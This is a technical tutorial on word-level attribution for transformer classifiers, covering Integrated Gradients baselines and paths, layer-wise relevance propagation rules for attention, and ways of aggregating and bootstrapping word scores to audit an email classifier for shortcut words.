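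*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same case for a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position. For that model, the mask token means "no information here". Generators that write from left to right have no such token, and their training doesn't teach them to treat zeros or padding as a missing word. The argument is somewhat weaker for a BERT classifier, because fine-tuning normally uses complete texts and may change how the model reacts to masks.

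When the baseline is a sample of real texts, the auditor computes the scores against each text and averages them. The averaged scores sum to F(x) minus the model's average output over the sample. A variant called Expected Gradients needs less computation because it takes the gradient at one random point on each path instead of at many evenly spaced points. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a comparison of methods for attributing a model's output to its internal components.

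Sampled baselines can hide the shortcut the audit is meant to find. Suppose the auditor explains an urgent email that begins with "forwarded" and draws the baselines from other urgent emails, seven in eight of which also begin with "forwarded". For those baselines, the first word's embedding is the same as in the input, so the word gets a score of zero. Its average score is then only an eighth of its average over the remaining baselines. Drawing baselines from the routine emails, where the word is rare, would largely avoid this.

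The opposite extreme is to use a single edited text as the baseline. Arora and colleagues pair each input with a counterfactual one and integrate between them. If the auditor's baseline is the same email with "forwarded" changed to "received" (and both words are single tokens), every other word stays the same along the path and scores zero. By completeness, "forwarded" gets the whole change in output, whatever the path. The auditor could get the same number without gradients by running the model once on each email.

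Evidence on how much the choice of baseline matters is mixed. Enguehard computed Integrated Gradients for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Masking the top 20% of words changed the log-probability of the predicted class by −0.954 with a padding baseline and by −1.96 with a mask-token baseline. Part of such a difference can come from the test itself. Gradient times input, which uses no baseline, also gave different results for BERT in the two sets of experiments (−0.454 and −0.263). The comprehensiveness test avoids filler tokens by deleting the top words and measuring the fall in the predicted class's probability. On this test, gradient times input scored 0.112 for DistilBERT in both sets, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.251 with padding and 0.445 with the mask token, so the baseline mattered a great deal for that model.

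Aghababaei and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. With their agency model, the zero, padding and average baselines performed about equally well, and the mask token was slightly but consistently worst. They chose zero, partly because that baseline gave the model output closest to 0, so the scores nearly summed to the model's output for the text. The type of network can't explain the disagreement, because Enguehard's tests also included a RoBERTa model, and the mask token improved its scores too. The two RoBERTa models were fine-tuned for different tasks, and a fine-tuned model's output for a row of mask tokens may depend on the task.

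Since no baseline is best everywhere, the auditor should compute scores for a few dozen texts with two or three baselines. If "forwarded" ranks near the top with all of them, the choice of baseline hardly affects that finding. If its rank varies, the auditor should report the results for each baseline. The auditor should also report the model's output at the baseline, which, like the bias of the linear classifier, isn't attributed to any word. If an email of mask tokens scores 1.2 in favour of "urgent", the word scores don't include that 1.2.

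### Points on the path that match no word

Halfway between the mask token and "smell" lies a vector that the model never saw in training. Gradients at such points could reflect how the model reacts to meaningless input rather than how it uses the word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, proposed a path that stays closer to real words. Their method builds it backward, from the word to the baseline:

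1. Find the nearest neighbours of the current word in the embedding space.
2. Pick one of them as an anchor. One version of the method chooses the neighbour that will need the smallest adjustment, and the other chooses the neighbour with the most dimensions already between the word and the baseline.
3. Adjust the remaining dimensions of the anchor so that they also lie between the two. The result is the next point on the path.
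4. Repeat from the anchor until the path has enough points, then join it to the baseline.

Completeness still holds, but the auditor can no longer shrink the gap by increasing m, because more anchors make the path longer rather than denser. Sanyal and Ren instead inserted midpoints between existing points. Three rounds of insertion cut the gap from 4.9% to 1.9% on one model, although the test result became slightly worse.

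The method was tested on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each fine-tuned on three sets of film reviews, with padding as the baseline. It beat ordinary Integrated Gradients in eight of the nine model-dataset combinations. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the average distance from points on the integration path to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227, and the drop in log-probability after masking the top-ranked words increased from 0.950 to 1.259.

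It is less clear that staying near real words caused the improvement. When the method picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, DistilBERT's result on the IMDB film reviews was −0.834, compared with −0.878 for the best version and −0.446 for Integrated Gradients. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between distance to real words and test results ranged from −0.68 to 1.00.

Enguehard pointed out that even if every point on the path were a real word, changing all the words at once would produce sentences with a different meaning or none. Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore moves one word at a time from the mask token to its actual embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. The table shows comprehensiveness on SST-2 (higher is better) for the three methods with both baselines.

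| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Integrated Gradients | mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Discretized | mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Sequential | mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

The discretized path does better than the straight one on all three models when the baseline is the padding token, but worse on all three when it is the mask token. The gain that Sanyal and Ren measured may therefore have come largely from compensating for a poor baseline. The sequential method does best in most columns, and its results depend little on the baseline token.

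The sequential method moves only one word at a time, so that word's total equals F(x) minus the output with the word masked, which Enguehard states as a form of completeness. This is a leave-one-out score that masks the word instead of deleting it. An auditor who wants only one score per word therefore doesn't need gradients, because masking each word in turn and rerunning the model gives the exact value. The equation may also help explain the method's good test results, since tests that remove the top-ranked words favor a method that ranks words by the effect of removing them.

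The sequential method therefore has the weaknesses of leave-one-out scores. For "not good" it gives "good" −3 and "not" −4, which sum to −7 although the output is −3. Redundant words such as "forwarded" and "fwd" each get zero. The method is also slow, taking about five days on a single graphics card to process 2,000 IMDB reviews for BERT.

Later work has not confirmed the sequential method's advantage over Integrated Gradients. Aghababaei and colleagues compared the two with a zero baseline and found the sequential method better only in comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. It took 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for Integrated Gradients. They left out the discretized method because it had shown no consistent improvement on RoBERTa.

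*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) raises Enguehard's point about whole sentences in the context of genetics. Moving each position to a valid genetic value still produces combinations that no observed person has, so the paper builds its path from the genotypes of real people. This would be hard to do with emails because they differ in length and word order.

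Suzuki, Hino and Murata (*LIG*, 2026) apply Integrated Gradients within single layers of BERT and also acknowledge that straight paths may pass through unfamiliar inputs. Their scores measure how token vectors influence one another from one layer to the next, so they don't show which path or baseline gives better word scores for a prediction.

In some generative models, the unfamiliar part of the path seems to make Integrated Gradients attributions noticeably worse. Liu and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and 20 steps, then replaced the top-ranked tokens with zeros and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct next token, where a larger drop indicates a better ranking. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 predicted the last word of a story passage, the change was −0.69 for Integrated Gradients and −1.12 for gradient times input, which needs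 only one gradient. The methods were nearly tied for the two Qwen2.5 models, and Integrated Gradients did better for the larger Gemma 3 model on translation, at −1.34 against −1.17.

Liu and colleagues suspect that points near the baseline distort the average, partly because of attention sinks. When they replaced the top tokens with padding instead of zeros, Llama's deficit remained but Gemma's advantage disappeared. They ranked tokens by norms, so the comparison provides little evidence about signed sums.

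*GrAInS* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It uses attribution to choose which tokens to base its steering of a model's behaviour on, and found Integrated Gradients more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input. An auditor of a generative model can check for the problem by plotting the explained output against α. If most of the change happens in the first few steps, where the text is almost blank, the scores depend mainly on inputs that the model never receives in use.

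## Computing layer-wise relevance propagation in a transformer

LRP runs the model only on the actual text, so it avoids the half-blank inputs that can distort Integrated Gradients. The auditor doesn't have to choose a baseline, and the calculation takes about as much computation as a single gradient. But someone has to choose a rule for dividing relevance at each kind of layer, and researchers still disagree about the rules for attention.

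### Conservation and the epsilon rule

Relevance starts as the output being explained, such as the "urgent" logit minus the "routine" logit. Each backward step divides a layer's relevance among the activations in the layer below, and the total should stay the same. This property, called conservation, is stricter than completeness, which concerns only the final scores, because it must hold at every layer.

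In a linear layer, each output number is zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where the xᵢ are the inputs, the wᵢⱼ are weights and bⱼ is a bias. The standard rule for such a layer is the epsilon rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

Each input gets a share of Rⱼ proportional to its contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ. If an input feeds several outputs, its relevance is the sum of its shares. The small positive number ε prevents division by zero.

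Suppose a neuron without a bias has two inputs that contribute 6 and −1, so its value z is 5. If the neuron's relevance is 10, the inputs get 6/5 × 10 = 12 and −1/5 × 10 = −2, which sum to 10. The neuron's relevance differs from its value because relevance depends on how later layers use that value.

If a bias of 5 is added, z becomes 10. The inputs still get 6 and −1, and the bias gets the other 5. Bach and colleagues treated a bias as an extra input with a constant value of one, so in their accounting no relevance is lost. But the bias's share is not passed back to earlier layers. A transformer can have biases in every layer, so the word scores may sum to much less or more than the explained output even when the code is correct. In their 2025 comparison of methods for language models, Arras and colleagues suggest setting all the biases to zero and checking whether the scores then sum to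 the model's new output.

The epsilon rule can also produce huge scores when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.9 and a relevance of 10, the inputs get 600 and −590. Setting ε to 0.1 reduces these to 300 and −295, but they now sum to 5 instead of 10. To reduce noise, developers of image models often use the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) saw no such noise in language models and used the epsilon rule for all their linear layers.

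### Going back through a transformer block

Most of a transformer block is easy to handle:

- The matrices that compute queries, keys and values, and those in the feedforward network, are linear layers, so the epsilon rule applies.
- An activation function turns one number into one other number. All the relevance of its output goes to its input, a step known as the identity rule.
- A residual connection adds a layer's output to the vector that entered the layer. Addition is a linear layer with weights of one. If the layer adds 3 to an incoming 2 and the sum has a relevance of 10, then 6 goes back through the layer and 4 goes directly to the incoming vector.

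The remaining operations are harder to propagate relevance through. Normalization subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the division is not linear. Attention computes a logit from a query and a key for every pair of tokens, turns the logits into weights with a softmax, and multiplies the weights by value vectors. The tokens affect both the weights and the values, so the relevance of each product can go to the weights, the values, or both.

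### Why plain gradients mislead

One could leave these operations to ordinary gradients. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed why this works badly. They started from the fact that gradient times input is itself a form of LRP, with a rule that follows from the chain rule of calculus:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) × (xᵢ/yⱼ) × R(yⱼ)

This allowed them to check conservation one layer at a time. For normalization they found

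ΣR(x) = (1 − Var(x)/(ε + Var(x))) × ΣR(y)

where ε is a tiny constant inside the normalization formula. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through. The reason is that doubling every number in a vector hardly changes the normalized vector, so the gradient shows no effect of the vector's size. Single numbers can still have large scores, but the positive and negative ones cancel.

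In attention, gradient times input counts a token's effect on the values and its effect on the weights, and the two together need not add up to the relevance of the output. If certain averages are zero, the total changes by

2 × Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x)ᵀ ∂f/∂yⱼ

Here Covⱼ(q, x) is the covariance between the attention logits and the token vectors, weighted by the attention of output token j. The logits depend on the token vectors, so this covariance is unlikely to be zero. Some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) therefore get too much relevance and others too little.

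To address this, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Normalization then becomes a linear layer, as does attention, because each attention output is a sum of values with fixed weights. The epsilon rule therefore applies to both. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation", but implementations differ. According to Arras and colleagues, early ones didn't pass relevance through the feedforward networks.

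CP-LRP explains what information the attention heads carried but not why they attended to it. Suppose "forwarded" makes a head attend strongly to "gas", and the value vector of "gas" then raises the "urgent" logit. CP-LRP assigns relevance to "gas" but none to "forwarded" for directing the attention. An audit with CP-LRP could miss a shortcut word that affects the output mainly by directing attention.

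### Sending relevance through the attention weights

Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to give credit for directing attention too. When two numbers multiply, each gets half the relevance of their product. For an attention layer with weights A, values V and output O, the weight that token j places on token i gets

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ × Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

where p runs over the dimensions of the output vector. The formula for Vᵢₚ is the same except that the sum runs over j. The 2 in the denominator is there because applying the epsilon rule to each factor separately would hand out all the relevance twice.

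The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax. If zᵢ is an attention logit and sᵢ the resulting weight, the rule is

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ × Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

Suppose a token attends to "gas" with weight 0.75 and to "meter" with weight 0.25, and their values in one dimension are 4 and −4. The output is 3 − 1 = 2, and we give it a relevance of 2.

| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
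| Value of "gas" | 3 | 1.5 |
| Value of "meter" | −1 | −0.5 |
| Weight on "gas" | 0 | 1.5 |
| Weight on "meter" | 0 | −0.5 |

Logits of 1.1 and 0 produce these weights. The softmax rule gives the logit for "gas" a relevance of 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1) ≈ 0.82 and the logit for "meter" a relevance of 0. Each logit is a sum of products of query and key numbers, so AttnLRP again divides its relevance equally, giving 0.41 each to the attending token's query and the key of "gas".

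The attention weights have a total relevance of 1, but only 0.82 reaches the logits. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the missing 0.18 to a hidden bias. A softmax over N zeros gives every token a weight of 1/N, so part of the softmax's output doesn't come from its input.

Earlier versions of LRP required exact conservation at the softmax. The identity rule, for instance, would give the logit for "meter" a relevance of −0.5. That logit is 0, so the next step of the backward pass divides by zero or by a tiny ε. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this on a passage about Mount Everest with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, the scores reached about ±10¹⁵. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, they stayed between −4 and 4.

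AttnLRP treats normalization as CP-LRP does. It also applies the equal split to the feedforward networks of models such as LLaMA 2, where one vector gates another by multiplying it. Ali and colleagues didn't cover such gates, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP for their comparison by treating the gate as a constant.

### LRP as a modified gradient

None of these rules needs special code for the backward pass. Ali and colleagues computed their method by marking some quantities as constants and then running gradient times input. Arras and colleagues extended this approach to AttnLRP and proved that it works for each type of layer. In the table, const(…) marks a quantity that keeps its value but has no gradient flowing through it. In PyTorch, `detach` does this.

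| Operation | What the modified model computes |
|---|---|
| Linear layer or addition | no change |
| Activation function g | z × const(g(z)/z) |
| Normalization | (z − mean) / const(standard deviation) |
| Attention weight times value, CP-LRP | const(a) × v |
| Attention weight times value, AttnLRP | ½av + const(½av) |
| Softmax, AttnLRP | no change |

Every formula gives the same value as the original operation, so the gradients change but the model's predictions don't. For example, the AttnLRP product still equals av, but its gradient with respect to a is ½v. Multiplying this gradient by a gives ½av, half the product, as the equal split requires. Linear layers need no change because gradient times input already follows the epsilon rule with ε set to zero, and it needs no ε because it involves no division.

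For the email classifier, the procedure is:

1. Replace the operations in the table and confirm that the logits are the same as before.
2. Run the email through the model and subtract the "routine" logit from the "urgent" logit.
3. Compute the gradient of this difference with respect to the embeddings, in one backward pass.
4. Multiply each gradient by the corresponding embedding value and add the results within each token, keeping their signs.
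5. Record the sum of the scores next to the explained output. The difference is the share of the biases and, with AttnLRP, of the softmax.

Arras and colleagues compared the speed of this modified-gradient approach with that of LXT, Achtibat and colleagues' toolbox, which computes relevance explicitly at every layer. Over 1,000 sentences, the modified gradient was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast for BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast for a small Llama 3.2 model, depending on the graphics card. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the approach outside language, on transformers that forecast numbers. It computes LRP in one backward pass, then averages the absolute scores over many samples to get a global score for each input.

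### One function, two sets of scores

Under implementation invariance, two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues made this one of their axioms for Integrated Gradients and showed that LRP can violate it when networks arrange their activation functions differently. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) proved that AttnLRP's rule for products also violates it.

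Their example is the function x₁x₂x₃, which outputs 24 for the inputs 2, 3 and 4. A program can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first.

| | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

With the first grouping, x₃ gets 12, half of the 24, and the product x₁x₂ gets the other 12, which splits into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. With the second grouping, x₁ gets 12. Setting any input to zero makes the output zero, so every leave-one-out score is 24 under both groupings. Achtibat and colleagues state the equal split for any number of factors, so it would give each input 8 if the program treated the product as a single operation. The difference between 6 and 12 comes entirely from the order in which the program multiplies.

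You et al. then looked for the same effect in a trained network. They built two attention networks without a softmax, one computing (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. The networks shared their weights, so they gave identical outputs, and they recognised handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. The AttnLRP scores of the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores. Integrated Gradients is implementation-invariant, so it gave both networks the same scores, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores. Implementation invariance therefore doesn't guarantee that scores reflect the effect of removing an input.

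Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which rules out this regrouping. The result still matters to an auditor who compares AttnLRP scores from different software, because two programs can arrange the same model's operations differently. The audit should record which implementation produced the scores.

### Does CP-LRP or AttnLRP better predict the effect of removing a word?

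You and colleagues also tested both methods on BERT classifiers fine-tuned on SST (single sentences from film reviews) and on IMDB (whole reviews). They hid one token at a time from the model's attention and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. For each text, they correlated these leave-one-out scores with each method's scores, then averaged the correlations across texts. They also ran a deletion test, which compares how the output changes when the least relevant tokens are removed first with how it changes when the most relevant are removed first. A larger difference is better.

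| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion test | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP tracks leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on SST, but the two are practically tied on IMDB. You et al. suggest that the words in long reviews are more closely correlated with one another. Redundant words, such as "forwarded" and "fwd", get leave-one-out scores near zero.

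This would also help explain why leave-one-out does less than half as well as either version of LRP in the IMDB deletion test, a surprising result in the table. That test removed 16 tokens at a time, while the leave-one-out scores came from hiding single tokens. A method that predicts the effect of one deletion well can predict the effect of many poorly, or the reverse.

The correlations could also make a method look worse than it is, because You et al. first scaled the scores for each text to sum to one. This reverses every sign if the original sum is negative.

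You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's lower correlation on SST to the softmax rule, which approximates the softmax linearly at the current logits. When the logits are large but similar, the weights are nearly equal and the approximation shows little difference between tokens, even though removing one could change the output a lot. To find where this matters, they switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in some of BERT's twelve layers.

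| Layers using CP-LRP | SST: correlation | IMDB: correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The SST results clearly support this, but the IMDB results don't, because switching the first six layers helped slightly more than switching the last six, and switching only the last two made the correlation worse.

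Most of the evidence for AttnLRP comes from deletion tests on larger models. Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from LLaMA 2's input and measured the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant tokens first and one for removing the most relevant first. On IMDB film reviews, AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72 and Integrated Gradients 1.23. On next-word prediction for Wikipedia articles, the scores were 10.93, 7.85 and 4.05, respectively. Integrated Gradients used 20 steps, which is at the low end of the usual range.

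Only about half of AttnLRP's lead comes from attention. When Achtibat and colleagues used the AttnLRP rules for attention alone, the IMDB score rose from 1.72 to 2.09. Using them for the feedforward gates as well raised it to 2.50. BERT has no such gates, which may partly explain why You and colleagues found a much smaller lead for AttnLRP on SST and none on IMDB. They write in their introduction that CP-LRP does worse in insertion and deletion tests, but their IMDB results contradict this.

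The best method also varies by type of model. Arras and colleagues found in tests on verb agreement that AttnLRP outperformed CP-LRP on BERT and Llama 3 but did worse on GPT-2, and they could not explain why.

For a BERT classifier, an auditor can compute both AttnLRP and CP-LRP, since each takes one backward pass. AttnLRP is the better default for a model with gated feedforward networks, such as Llama. If "forwarded" ranks high with AttnLRP and low with CP-LRP, the word may affect the prediction mainly by directing attention to other words, though AttnLRP's softmax rule could also have inflated its score. Deleting the word from some emails would show whether it affects the prediction at all.

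### Relevance that belongs to positions

A transformer has no built-in representation of word order, so developers supply it with position information. BERT adds a learned position vector to each word's embedding. Llama and many other recent models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing versions of LRP ignore this information and so lose any relevance that belongs to it.

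For BERT, they use the epsilon rule for addition. If one dimension of the word embedding is 0.4, the position vector adds 0.2, and the sum has a relevance of 3, then the word gets 2 and the position gets 1. For models that rotate queries and keys, they assign relevance to the rotation in every layer. The rotation gets half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key.

Separating the relevance of a word from that of its position could help with a word such as "forwarded", which always begins the email. High relevance for the first position would suggest that the word's position matters as well as the word itself. An auditor of BERT who needs only one score per token can avoid the loss more simply by multiplying the gradient by the sum of the word and position vectors. Ali and colleagues treated this sum as the input when they tested conservation.

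Bakish and colleagues compared their method with AttnLRP on Llama models fine-tuned on IMDB. They added or removed tokens in order of relevance and measured the error in the model's output. For LLaMA 2, their method reduced the error by 14.5% when adding tokens and by 3% when removing them. For the smaller TinyLlama, it reduced the error by 39% when adding tokens but increased it slightly when removing them. The paper also reports a 51% reduction for TinyLlama from a variant that uses only position relevance. For Llama 3 answering multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning, the error fell by about 8%.

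It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the positions, because the method also adds up only the positive parts when it combines the relevance of words and positions. The method did worse than AttnLRP on one of the two measures for LLaMA 2 without the step that collects positive position relevance separately from each layer. Discarding negative relevance is also a serious drawback in an audit. An auditor could keep the position rules and add the parts with their signs, but Bakish and colleagues' results don't show how well that would work.

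### Applying LRP to new architectures

LRP software usually defines a rule for each module of a network, such as an attention layer, so a new architecture needs new code. LXT, for instance, contains a modified copy of every model family it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which instead defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as adding and multiplying arrays. DynamicLRP follows the record of operations that PyTorch already keeps for computing gradients.

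This record lacks some of the numbers that LRP needs. The gradient of a sum a + b with respect to each term is 1, so PyTorch doesn't store a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance between the two terms. When DynamicLRP reaches such an addition, it creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then calculates the postponed relevance.

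DynamicLRP's rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including BERT-style and Llama models, speech recognisers and Mamba, a language model without attention. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's score in a deletion test and processed 9.74 images per second, compared with 6.02 for AttnLRP, but used 1.6 GB of memory, compared with 0.96 GB. Lee and Millan Arias also tested it on text models that answer questions about a passage. The highest-scoring token was inside the model's answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa and 98.6% for Flan-T5. They didn't run AttnLRP on these text models, so the results show gains in coverage and speed but don't show whether DynamicLRP's word scores are more faithful.

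Auditors should check how DynamicLRP handles signs. The DynamicLRP paper illustrates its treatment of addition with a rule that splits relevance between two terms in proportion to their absolute values. With terms of 6 and −1 and a relevance of 10, this rule gives about 8.6 and 1.4, so the term that lowered the sum gets a positive score. Bach and colleagues warned against this kind of rule in their original paper on LRP. An auditor who wants to know which class a word supports should use the epsilon rule for the residual additions in every transformer block.

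## Averaging word scores over a corpus

Integrated Gradients and LRP explain one email at a time. Reading thousands of highlighted emails would take days, and a random handful may be unusual, so auditors usually combine the scores into one ranked list of words. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers about their explanation tools, and all ten used such rankings somewhere in their work. Words are usually ranked by mean absolute score, which the popular SHAP software computes. Okeson and colleagues studied tabular data, where every row has the same columns. Text is harder to average because a few words occur thousands of times and most occur only once or twice.

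### From scored emails to a ranked list

For the gas company's two-class classifier, the procedure is:

1. Score every email in the test set, explaining the same output each time, such as the "urgent" logit minus the "routine" logit.
2. Add the token scores within each word. Save one row per occurrence, with the word, its score, its position, its neighbouring words, and the email's identifier and correct label.
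3. Decide which forms count as one word. Merging "Forwarded" with "forwarded" gives more occurrences to average, but hides a model that reacts only to the capitalised form.
4. Group the rows by word and by correct label, and combine the scores in each group.
5. Estimate how much each result would change with a different sample of emails.
6. For every word near the top, read the emails where it scored highest and lowest, plus a few random ones.

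Grouping a word's scores by label shows whether it has the same effect in both classes. If the mean score of "forwarded" is 1.8 in the urgent emails and 0.2 in the 30 routine ones that contain it, something else in those 30 is weakening its effect, and the auditor should read them to find out what.

Grouping emails by their predicted label is riskier. The model labels an email "urgent" when the email's word scores add up to a large enough total, so most words will tend to score higher in those emails than in others, whether or not they matter much.

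Scores from different emails are also not fully comparable. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) point out in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* that the size of the scores depends on the number of words in the text and on the output being divided among them. There is more to divide when the explained output is 6 than when it is 1. An auditor can divide each score by the sum of the absolute scores in its email, which keeps the signs. This gives an email that is borderline for the model as much weight as a clear case, so it is worth ranking the words both with and without this division.

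### Five ways to combine the scores

Suppose a word occurs n times in a group, with scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ.

| Statistic | Formula | Words it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ | common words |
| Mean | sum / n | rare words with one extreme score |
| Mean absolute value | (abs(s₁) + … + abs(sₙ)) / n | words with strong effects in either direction, and words with noisy scores |
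| First-place share | texts where the word scores highest / texts containing the word | words that outweigh the rest of the text |
| Frequency-adjusted mean | mean × n / (n + k) | words with a high mean over enough occurrences |

The share of emails in which a word ranks first doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so it avoids the problem of comparing them across emails. But a word can rank first in a long email by a tiny margin, and two words that always appear together can keep each other from ranking first.

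An email that mentions "gas" six times adds six rows to the average. To count each email once, the auditor can first add up a word's scores within the email. The order matters when the auditor also takes absolute values. If "gas" scores 0.9 and −0.9 in the same email, adding first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 1.8. Havaldar and colleagues describe both orders. Adding first keeps each text's word scores consistent with the model's output, because their total doesn't change.

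### Common words and typos

In the test set of a classifier that flags customer complaints, "the" might occur 10,000 times with a mean score of 0.01, "refund" 50 times with a mean of 1.0, and the typo "brokne" once with a score of 1.5.

| Word | Occurrences | Sum | Mean | Mean × n/(n + 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| refund | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.714 |
| brokne | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.071 |

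Ranking words by their summed scores puts "the" first, although it hardly affects any single text. Ranking by the mean puts the typo first, based on one text. The frequency-adjusted mean ranks "refund" first, which is the word an auditor would want to look at.

Multiplying by n/(n + 20) has the same effect as adding 20 imaginary occurrences with a score of zero. This divides the average score of a word that occurs once by 21, but barely changes the average for a word that occurs 10,000 times. The choice of k = 20 matters little in this example, since any k between about 0.5 and 9,900 puts "refund" first. On a real list, the order of neighbouring words will change with k, so an auditor should try a few values and see which words stay near the top.

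### Scores that cancel

Suppose "good" scores +1 when it stands alone and −1 after "not", as in the example from the section on Integrated Gradients. If half of its uses in the corpus are negated, its signed mean is 0 and its mean absolute score is 1. A ranking by signed mean would put "good" among the words that don't affect the model's output.

The mean absolute value catches this case, but random errors don't cancel in it as they do in a signed mean. If the scores of "the" are noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, its mean absolute score is about 0.04, and more occurrences won't bring it closer to zero. The mean absolute value also doesn't show which class a word supports.

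An auditor should therefore list both the signed mean and the absolute mean. When the absolute mean is much larger, the next step is to split the occurrences by context, here by whether "not" comes just before the word. For "good", this split gives means of +1 and −1. A word with noisy scores would have a mean near zero on both sides of any such split.

### How stable the ranking is

If the 50 scores of "refund" have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the mean is 0.8/√50 ≈ 0.11, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.78 to 1.22. This calculation assumes the occurrences are independent. If they all come from five emails by the same customer, the effective sample size is much smaller than 50 and the interval is much too narrow.

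The bootstrap handles this by resampling whole emails:

1. From the 2,000 emails in the test set, draw 2,000 at random, allowing repeats.
2. Recompute the ranking from the drawn emails and their saved scores.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. For each word, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its results, and how often it appeared among the top 20.

No new gradients are necessary, so this takes little time. Emails from the same customer or the same conversation should be drawn together.

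The bootstrap fails for very rare words. A typo that occurs in one email is missing from about 37% of the samples and has a mean of 1.5 in all the others, so its interval has zero width and the mean looks certain. Requiring a minimum number of emails per word prevents this.

Luck also inflates the scores of the top words, because some of 10,000 words will have high means by chance and a ranking favors those words. Ranking the words on one half of the emails and reporting their scores on the other half corrects this. Ravuru and Srivastava take the same precaution with statistics about labels, requiring a pattern to predict the label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

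All these intervals measure only the uncertainty from which emails were sampled. If an attribution method systematically scores some kinds of token too high, averaging over more emails won't remove the error.

### Which aggregation works best?

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) compares several ways of combining scores on real classifiers. It uses an explanation method called Anchor rather than gradients or LRP. Anchor keeps one word in place while a language model replaces other words at random. If the prediction nearly always stays the same, the word is an anchor, so each occurrence gets a yes or a no instead of a score.

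For a given class, write A⁺ for the number of times a word is an anchor in texts that the model assigns to that class, and A⁻ for the number of times it occurs in them without being one. Mor and colleagues compared four main functions:

- The square root, √A⁺, comes from the original work on LIME.
- The average, A⁺/(A⁺ + A⁻), is the share of the word's occurrences that are anchors.
- The homogeneity-weighted importance multiplies √A⁺ by a factor that is close to 1 if the word is an anchor for one class only and close to 0 if it is spread evenly over all classes.
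- The probabilistic score estimates how often the word would be chosen as a genuine anchor once noise has been subtracted.

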